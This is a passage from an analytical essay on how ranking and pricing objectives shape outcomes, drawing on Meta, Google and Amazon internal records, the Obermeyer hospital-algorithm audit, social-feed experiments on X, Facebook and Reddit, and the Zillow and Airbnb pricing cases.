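Until then Facebook had relied partly on demotions, which could cut a bad post's score in half. But a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of a feed. Facebook said it was continuing to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

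The 2018 weights look like a measurement mistake made in a hurry. That explanation is less convincing by April 2020, because Zuckerberg had heard the case against the downstream term and still prioritized MSI.

### Goals for time spent

At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a young woman accused Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube of addicting her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12 per cent in 2016, according to a news report quoted by Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry. Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend.

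Zuckerberg answered that the company once had such goals and that he later decided against them, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026) reports that he dated the change to 2017 in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico. The Facebook records fit this account. When Facebook introduced MSI in January 2018, Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, said the company had been slightly overvaluing time. Most of the internal documents that focused on time dated from 2017 or 2018, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

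A 2022 document still set out "milestones" for time spent on Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, or about 5 per cent a year. Zuckerberg disputed that these were goals, and KQ2 quotes him calling the increase "something we expect to see" if the company did good work. In a performance review from the same year, Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, said his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, as measured by time and sharing, particularly among teenagers.

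A milestone is a forecast unless managers have to explain missing it. If they have to explain why use reached only 43 minutes instead of 46, they will avoid changes that reduce viewing, which makes the milestone a goal in practice.

Zuckerberg defended time spent as a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable, assuming that people do more of something if it is useful. Lanier asked whether people would also do more of something if they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg conceded that this could be true but did not think it applied to Instagram. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer visits can come from either cause, so the rise to 46 minutes would not by itself support either side.

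He also testified that he did not care about the next quarter's results and that teenagers brought in less than 1 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue. This is evidence against a motive of quick profit. It is weaker evidence against a long-term profit motive, because teenagers grow up, and employees wrote in emails that he had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017.

### The break reminder

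Instagram launched "Take a Break" in December 2021. The feature suggests that users pause after a set period on the app. At first, users had to switch it on themselves. Mosseri wrote at the time that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who turned it on in early tests kept it on, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

George Volichenko, a data scientist who joined Instagram's well-being team in April 2022, measured how many teenagers turned the reminder on. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports his result as roughly 2 in every 1,000 weekly teenage users. At those rates, 2,000 out of a million teenagers would turn the reminder on and at least 1,800 would keep it. Mosseri's figure could be accurate, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers the feature reached. Michigan Public (2026) reports a higher figure of 1.8 per cent from another internal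 document, perhaps because that document covered a different period or counted use differently.

Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, since people are far more likely to use a feature if they have to opt out of it. He told a jury in Oakland in August 2026 that the team did not get approval because the change would hurt "core metrics". Ortutay (2026) explains in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* that these metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. Volichenko also described a fear that several levels of managers would have to explain to their superiors why the numbers had dropped. If he is right, the core metrics worked as goals, even if Meta didn't call them that.

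A break reminder works only if it gets some people to use the app less. A company that rejects features because they reduce time on the app will therefore accept a reminder only if everybody ignores it.

Mosseri replied that most teenagers hadn't wanted the feature and that Instagram had gone ahead with it anyway, as one of many safety measures. He said the reminders had helped less than the company had hoped. Meta made the feature the default for teenagers in late 2024, which in his view made the early figures irrelevant. A lawyer for the states that brought the case pointed out that they had already sued by then. SBS reports that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company knew fewer people would use such tools if they were off by default.

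The testimony gives a reason for the refusal but doesn't identify who made the decision. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and a witness for the states, said that only Zuckerberg could have changed the company's focus on user numbers, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Béjar is a critic of Meta and was speaking about the whole company, and his statement doesn't show that the proposal ever reached Zuckerberg.

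### A limit on the cost of removing scam adverts

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces that article and later ones. According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match adverts to users' interests. The system treats a click as a sign of interest, so it shows more scam adverts to the people whose clicks suggest they may fall for them.

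According to a document from February 2025, a separate team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote of "specific revenue guardrails". Guardrail metrics usually stop a team from damaging the product while it pursues growth, but this one limited how much revenue a safety team could cost the company.

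Another document put Meta's revenue from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. The limit was about 4 per cent of that, but the team could have removed more than 4 per cent of these adverts because another advertiser usually takes the space when Meta removes one. If the replacements paid 80 per cent as much, removing $675 million of scam adverts would cost Meta $135 million. However, the limit also had to cover honest adverts that the team blocked by mistake.

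Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. If banning were the only option, this threshold would make sense only if Meta considered banning one honest advertiser as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). But Meta had another option, which was to charge suspected fraudsters more in its advertising auctions. They won fewer auctions but paid more for those they won, which made up for some of the lost revenue.

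Meta's spokesman, Stone, said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the documents a "selective view" and said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. He also said that charging suspected scam advertisers more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue. The manager's wording suggests that the limit was real, but Reuters does not report what would have happened if the team had exceeded the figure.

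The records from China give more detail about who had authority. In the second half of 2024, an anti-fraud team cut banned adverts from 19 to 9 per cent of Meta's Chinese revenue. According to a document, the company then asked the team to pause, following a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 per cent. Reuters could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had said. Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

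Meta did plan to gradually lower the share of its total revenue that came from scams and other banned adverts, from an estimated 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 5.8 per cent in 2027. Stone said that the first figure was rough and too high. But poor measurement explains little here, since the company had estimated the harm, found a remedy that worked and calculated its cost.

### Google's dispute over counting queries

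In emails from 2019, Google's managers argued over whether to set targets for the number of searches. Bing's team had already found that worse results can make people search more. The emails became public in 2023 during the US government's antitrust case over Google's dominance of search.

In early February 2019, finance staff wanted Google's search team to aim for more daily users in the United States and Germany. Google's goals for the year were also due to include a 2 per cent rise in commercial queries. Shashi Thakur, a senior engineer in search, refused to promise a precise number of users and objected to the query target. In the thread *Re: Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), Thakur compares search to a shopping mall. A mall's owners want people to return often and visit many shops, but a shop that helps customers find things quickly will show them fewer products per visit. Better search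 could therefore reduce queries at first and increase them later.

Nick Fox, the head of product for search, explained the advertising team's side with a formula, revenue = price × quantity. The advertising team was doing all it could to raise the price, and felt that the search team was not doing enough to raise the quantity. A colleague eventually had the query figure removed from the company's list of goals for an unrelated reason, that a leak might raise investors' expectations.

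On 5 February the advertising team declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because revenue was falling behind its forecast. In the notice (Fisher and Dischler, 2019, *Fwd: CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*), the team listed slow growth in queries as one of three causes and asked the search team to help analyse it. The next morning Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote that his team was getting "too close to the money". Three months earlier he had told colleagues that growth was right but that it was critical to translate it into benefit for users first (Gomes, 2018, *Fwd: Wired*).

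When the emergency ended in March, Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, told Gomes that queries were still weak and that the year's plan would need "drastic steps". In a draft reply, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* dates to 23 March, Gomes wrote that Google could easily raise queries by making search worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. Even if the company refused to do such things, he argued, using queries to judge new features would have a "subtly bad effect". If two designs satisfy users equally well, but people need one query with the first and an average of 1.1 with the second, a team that judges designs by queries will choose the second without anyone deciding to make search worse.

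Gomes never sent the draft. He testified that he had written it in a moment of annoyance and would never have considered the harmful options (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). He and Raghavan later agreed on a different measure, "semantic user needs", which groups related queries. Searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" count as one need, and a search for a restaurant would add a second. Gomes therefore largely won the argument about the metric. He left the post about a year later and Raghavan replaced him, but his testimony does not connect his departure to the argument.

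Query volume still influenced decisions that spring. In *Re: Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising manager, asked the team behind Google's Chrome browser for more queries to help meet the quarter's revenue target. One option was to undo a change to the browser's address bar that had been live for seven months. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, resisted because everyone agreed that this would be worse for users. He offered other changes, including moving search suggestions nearer the top of the address bar's list. But he added that, in hindsight, they would probably have delayed the original change until they could balance it with others that raised queries. Users would then have waited for a feature that Google's managers agreed was better for them, which is close to the effect Gomes had described.

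Google replied publicly that its advertising systems do not affect the unpaid results people see, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The emails do not contradict this, because they concern team targets, the timing of launches and the order of suggestions in a browser, all of which can change without affecting the ranking of web pages.

### Profit in Amazon's product search

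The evidence about Amazon is weaker because it comes from unnamed people rather than published documents. In September 2019, Dana Mattioli reported in the Wall Street Journal that Amazon had adjusted its product search late in 2018 to favour items that earned the company more. People who had worked on the project described a long dispute between retail managers, who wanted the change, and search engineers, who thought it would be bad for customers. Amazon's lawyers reportedly rejected a proposal to put profit directly into the ranking formula because they thought doing so might cause trouble with competition authorities.

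According to the report, engineers instead added variables that correlated with higher profit, and Amazon considered profitability when it tested new variables. Such a test can favour profitable goods without any profit term in the formula. Suppose engineers propose two new variables. The first raises orders by 1 per cent and lowers profit by 0.5 per cent, while the second raises orders by 0.6 per cent and profit by 0.4 per cent. A committee that rejects any variable that reduces profit will approve only the second. After many such decisions, the ranking will favour profitable goods even if every variable in it appears to be about customers.

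Amazon replied that it had not changed its ranking criteria to include profitability, though it had considered long-term profitability for many years when introducing changes. The denial and the report could both be true if Amazon meant the ranking score and its former engineers meant the metric for deciding which changes to introduce.

### Documents that one side has chosen

Emails and memos written at the time are strong evidence of what people knew, who could refuse a proposal and what reasons they gave. They are usually better than testimony given years later, when witnesses know what is at stake. At the Oakland trial, lawyers showed Fogu a passage saying that the company would sometimes rather accept a fine than comply with a regulator. He said several times that he did not remember whether he had written it.

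Leaked and court documents are poor evidence of how often companies make such decisions. If a plaintiff's lawyers find documents showing 20 decisions in which growth took priority over safety, they will show the jury the same documents whether the company made 25 such decisions or 1,000. Haugen also chose what to copy, and reporters chose what to quote. The companies can respond with their own documents, but they have reasons to keep many of them private. In Dischler's email, redactions hide the sizes of the revenue shortfall and the expected gain in queries, so a reader cannot tell how much money Google's managers were weighing against a better address bar.

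Internal records also cannot settle whether a ranking system harmed people. A memo warning of harm shows only that its author believed it, and even a careful internal study may cover only one country or one month. Outside experiments are better suited to that question.

Disputes also produce more records than routine choices. An argument between two executives can produce dozens of emails, while an engineer who sets a weight without objection may leave only a line of code. Leaks and lawsuits therefore probably overstate how often firms knowingly put their own interests first, and fieldwork probably understates it.

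## Patient ranking and social feeds: audits and experiments by outsiders

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the product's scores, its inputs, its target variable and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders can rarely get for a system in use. They could therefore trace a harm to a single choice, the outcome the vendor had trained its model to predict.

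### Predicting cost instead of illness

The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost was a reasonable stand-in because sicker people generally receive more treatment, insurance claims record what that treatment costs, and there is no single way to measure health. The programme also aimed to cut costs. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

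Cost is a poor stand-in for illness when equally ill people receive different amounts of care. All the patients in the study had insurance, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. If two equally ill patients cost $12,000 and $10,200 a year, a model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient lower. The vendor had left race out of the model's inputs, but this did not help because the bias was in the cost figures the model was trained to predict.

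To measure the bias, the researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the same scores. If the score measured need, patients with the same score would be equally ill on average. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

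The same scores looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A vendor that checked only how well the model predicted cost, its target, would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

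They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
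| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed much less. Even for a hospital that cared only about money, avoidable costs were a better target than total cost. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on avoidable costs identified more of those.

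Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the vendor, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then used past data to test a new target that combined health with cost. It cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758, but the test did not change anyone's care. They hoped to build a better target into a later version of the product.

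The vendor's response is consistent with an honest measurement mistake. Nobody had gamed the score, and the vendor was willing to change the target once it learned of the effects.

### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

Researchers auditing a social feed have no independent measure, such as medical records, of what the feed should have shown, so they compare it with another feed. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) with 806 American users. Their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

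A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, as a chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary).

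| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means a random tweet from the ranked feed is angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63 per cent of the time. For a difference of 0.24, the figure is 57 per cent.

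The ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including both happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking kept people on the platform longer. In politics, then, the tweets that held attention were not the ones people said they wanted, much as the model of impulsive and considered wishes would predict.

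The audit recorded feelings just after reading, so it cannot show whether they lasted. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The comparison with the chronological feed may understate the effect of ranking, because ranking influences which accounts people follow and what authors write, and both shape the chronological feed.

### Ranking by what users say they want

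Milli and colleagues used the same survey to build a third feed. Participants had each rated roughly 20 tweets, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to whether they wanted to see more like each one. The new feed contained the ten tweets with the most favourable answers, with ties broken at random. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, and its tweets made readers happier.

Ranking by users' stated preferences also favoured the reader's own side. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. A platform could therefore give users what they ask for without reducing hostility between them. Measuring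 users' wishes better would not fix this, because the objective leaves out the effect on other people.

Milli and colleagues avoided much of the problem by breaking ties in favor of tweets that didn't attack the other party. Suppose a reader says "yes" to 14 of 20 tweets, and 4 of those 14 attack the other party. Ten chosen at random from the 14 would include about three attacks, but the feed can show the ten without attacks instead, and the reader still gets ten wanted tweets. This small change to the rule sharply reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

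These results were exploratory and came from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform has far more posts to choose from, perhaps including civil ones by opponents that users would welcome, but it would have to predict how most users would answer.

### Switching a feed's ranking off and on

To learn whether ranking changes political attitudes, researchers have to change what people see over weeks or months. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Columbia Journalism Review puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

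People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uvincil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation (the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one) did not detectably change over the three months. Related experiments with Meta reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises them as finding no change in political attitudes either.

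Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. If those changes reduced false or inflammatory posts, the experiment would understate the effect of Facebook's normal ranking.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found another reason such an experiment might miss an effect. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

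| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed almost nothing, even though that part of the experiment was about three times as large.

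This is probably because people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If someone follows 50 accounts and ranking leads them to follow 10 more, their feed will still draw on all 60 after they turn ranking off. Most users in the Meta experiment would already have followed accounts they found through ranking before it started.

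The explanation fits the data but isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Gauthier and colleagues found that adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

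In the experiment, posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so X was clearly promoting popular material. The political slant could come from which posts were popular on X that summer, from other parts of the formula, or from both, so the experiment does not show that an engagement objective favours conservatives in general.

### Moving hostile posts down

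Another approach is to leave most of the ranking alone and move only one kind of post. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, describes how researchers can do this without the platform's help. They use a browser extension that intercepts the platform's posts and reorders them before the user sees them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study *Science* published in 2025. A large language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

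The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with normal feeds for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a trial that moved hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group. The other 529 were in a trial that added more hostile posts. Everyone rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down raised warmth by 2.1 points relative to the normal feed, and adding more lowered it by 2.5. Both results are only just statistically significant. The 95 per cent range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

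In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling about 5 points less angry when they saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and judged that any effect would be small. But users reposted 0.46 per cent of posts when the extension moved hostile ones down, against 0.74 per cent with the normal feed. When the extension added hostile posts, they reposted 1.07 per cent, against 0.52 per cent. The experiment was too small to tell whether these gaps are real or due to chance. If they are real, a team that used reposts as its decision metric would reject the first change and welcome the second.

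### Bridging and other alternative rankings

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose one post scores 5 out of 5 with one party and 2 with the other, while a second scores 3 with both. Ranking by average score puts the first post on top, 3.5 to 3, but a bridging rule that ranks posts by the lower of their two scores puts the second on top, 3 to 2. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, relies on a similar idea.

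Other versions rank by helpful qualities in the writing itself. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) tested this on news comments and also reports gains in perceived trustworthiness and interest.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. They chose three through a competition and picked the other two themselves. The sample was 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The experiment ran for six months, and by the last survey, in January 2025, participants had used the new rankings for roughly three to four months.

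The table gives effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level. A negative number means less polarisation in the third column but a worse experience in the fourth.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
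| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources across the political range | −0.044* | −0.068* |

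Taken together, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would be less polarised than one from the control group about 50.8 per cent of the time. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

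The results in the table are too uncertain to pick a winner. Each polarisation estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.035, so chance could explain the difference between the best and worst results. Diverse Approval also relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would value, which nobody had systematically checked, so its weak result may reflect poor predictions rather than a flaw in bridging.

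Adding news reduced polarisation, but the last column shows that people reported worse experiences. This is almost the reverse of the problem with stated preferences in the Twitter audit, where people got tweets they wanted but heard less from their opponents. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. A platform that judged Add News by user satisfaction alone would probably drop it.

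The effect on daily use also varied, with the new rankings reducing it by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but raising it by about 19 seconds on X. The paper's subtitle says less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which describes the result for X better than the other two. That result suggests that X's own ranking was not already maximising the time these users spent on the platform. But the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so some of the extra time may have come from people's phones. X may also prioritise return visits or advertising revenue over time spent.

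About 17,000 people installed the extension, a little over half kept it for a week, and only 3,739 completed the last survey. The researchers found no sign that people left some groups faster than others, which supports comparing the groups. But people willing to keep such an extension for months may not react like ordinary users. Google's Jigsaw unit built the classifiers used in the first two rankings and helped fund that part of the work.

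### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of change | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, on X | Seven weeks | More conservative views on issues, but no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, on X | Seven weeks | None detected |
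| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added, on X | One week | About 2 points on a 100-point warmth scale |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, on three platforms | Three to four months | Gap in warmth 1.5 points smaller |

The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither of the two experiments that switched users between ranked and chronological feeds found an effect on affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect on opinions about current issues, which may change more easily than feelings about a party.

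Timing also matters because the Twitter audit recorded how people said they felt after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes over weeks and months. A feed could make someone angry every evening without changing their answer to a survey in December. Piccardi and colleagues found this pattern for anger, but the change in warmth was still there the day after their experiment ended.

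Switching people to a chronological feed also changes many things at once, which can hide the effect of any one of them. Suppose a ranked feed of 100 posts contains 20 political ones, half of them hostile, while the chronological feed contains 30, a third of them hostile. Both contain 10 hostile posts, so the experiment may detect no change in polarisation even if hostile posts do polarise people. Moving only the hostile posts tests their effect more directly. But it reveals less about the platform's objective as a whole, which also determines how much sport, news and family gossip people see.

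Results from one platform may not apply to another. X is unusually political, and Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political or social content. An effect of 2 points among these users could easily be too small to detect among people who see little political content.

All of these experiments, like a platform's own A/B tests, changed what some people saw while authors kept writing for the existing ranking. Stray and colleagues expect a bridging formula to do more good if a whole platform adopts it, because journalists and politicians would then have a reason to write more constructively.

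That is plausible, but authors might also learn to imitate whatever the formula rewards. One of the experiment's classifiers was meant to detect nuance but mostly measured comment length, and the team removed it. If a platform had kept it, people who wrote long comments would have gained readers.

### What outsiders cannot vary

A browser extension can reorder only the posts the platform has already sent. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that was usually the first few dozen, and the extension did not move adverts or posts that had no text. Some rankings added posts the researchers had collected themselves. But the researchers could not search the whole platform for better candidates, retrain its models on a different target variable or change the feed in its phone app.

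Outsiders also cannot isolate the effect of a single weight. Switching to a chronological feed removes the whole ranking formula, including any terms for quality or safety, so it cannot show what would happen if X kept its models and halved the weight on replies. Published code can reveal the weight, but only X can change it for a random group of users.

Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which gave them a much larger sample than Gauthier and colleagues, who had to rely mostly on participants' reports that they had kept to the assigned feed. But in such a collaboration the platform still controls the ranking in the comparison group and can change it during the study, as Meta did.

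Outsiders can observe what happens when a company changes its objective for everybody. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked more than 5 million posts by 40 news organisations. Reactions to them fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, after Meta reduced the priority of news. Reactions to 21 non-news pages rose over the same period, so a general loss of interest in Facebook is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers could not tell from reactions how many people saw the posts, or what they thought about politics afterwards. They also had no random group of users who kept the old feed for comparison.

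## Pricing systems: case records, market data and simulations

A pricing team can compare outcomes in money, but it still has to decide whose money the system counts and over what period. The objective "maximise revenue" can lead to quite different prices depending on those decisions.

### Whose money, and over how long

Suppose a host lets a flat through a booking platform that keeps 15 per cent of what guests pay. Each booked night costs the host £40 in cleaning, laundry and wear.

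| Nightly price | Nights booked | Guests pay | Platform's commission | Host's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | 30 | £1,800 | £270 | £330 |
| £80 | 26 | £2,080 | £312 | £728 |
| £100 | 22 | £2,200 | £330 | £990 |
| £120 | 18 | £2,160 | £324 | £1,116 |
| £140 | 14 | £1,960 | £294 | £1,106 |

A pricing system that maximises occupancy charges £60. One that maximises commission charges £100, because commission is a fixed share of revenue and the platform does not pay the host's £40 cost. The host would do best at £120. Lowering the price from £120 to £100 earns the platform £6 more and costs the host £126. Guests also prefer £100 to £120, so an objective that ignores a seller's costs can be good for buyers.

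The period over which income is counted also matters. Suppose a landlord can let an empty flat today for £950 a month, or hold out for £1,000 and find a tenant after a month. Over the first year, the lower rent brings in £11,400 and the higher rent £11,000. Over two years, if the tenant stays, the lower rent brings in £22,800 and the higher rent £23,000. Software that maximises one year's income would therefore set the rent at £950, while software that maximises two years' income would set it at £1,000 and leave the flat empty for a month.

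### Zillow's push for volume

The American property site Zillow began buying houses in 2018 to repair lightly and resell. It based its offers on its models' predictions of what each house would sell for some months later. In early 2021 house prices rose faster than the models predicted, so Zillow's offers were too low and it bought fewer houses than planned. Parker and Putzier of the Wall Street Journal report in *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) that managers responded with a drive to buy more, known as Project Ketchup, and raised the offers. Shareholders who later sued the company alleged that managers had added to the models' figures.

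In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of its unsold houses by $304 million, and in November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

Forecasting errors and a push for volume make each other worse. Suppose three houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values them at $285,000, $300,000 and $315,000. Its average error is zero, but the owners know their local market and refuse anything below $295,000. The company therefore buys only the two houses it has not undervalued and overpays by $15,000 in total. If managers then add $15,000 to every offer, all three owners accept. Purchases rise by half, while the overpayment triples to $45,000. A manager whose target is the number of houses bought would see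 only an improvement until the company tried to resell the houses.

Zillow lost its own money, and people who sold to it at high prices gained, so this looks like a bad proxy rather than a plan to profit at anyone's expense. The public record doesn't show how much of the loss came from the managers' increases and how much from the forecasts.

### Airbnb's prices for its hosts

Airbnb's Smart Pricing sets nightly prices for hosts who switch it on, within limits they choose. In *Customized Regression Model for Airbnb Dynamic Pricing*, Ye, Qian and colleagues (2018), who worked at Airbnb, found it hard to estimate demand for each listing well enough to maximise revenue directly, so they trained the model on a simpler rule. The suggested price should have been at least what the guest paid if the night sold, and lower than the host's asking price if it did not. This rule treats every unsold night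 as overpriced, even when the host would rather leave it empty than accept less.

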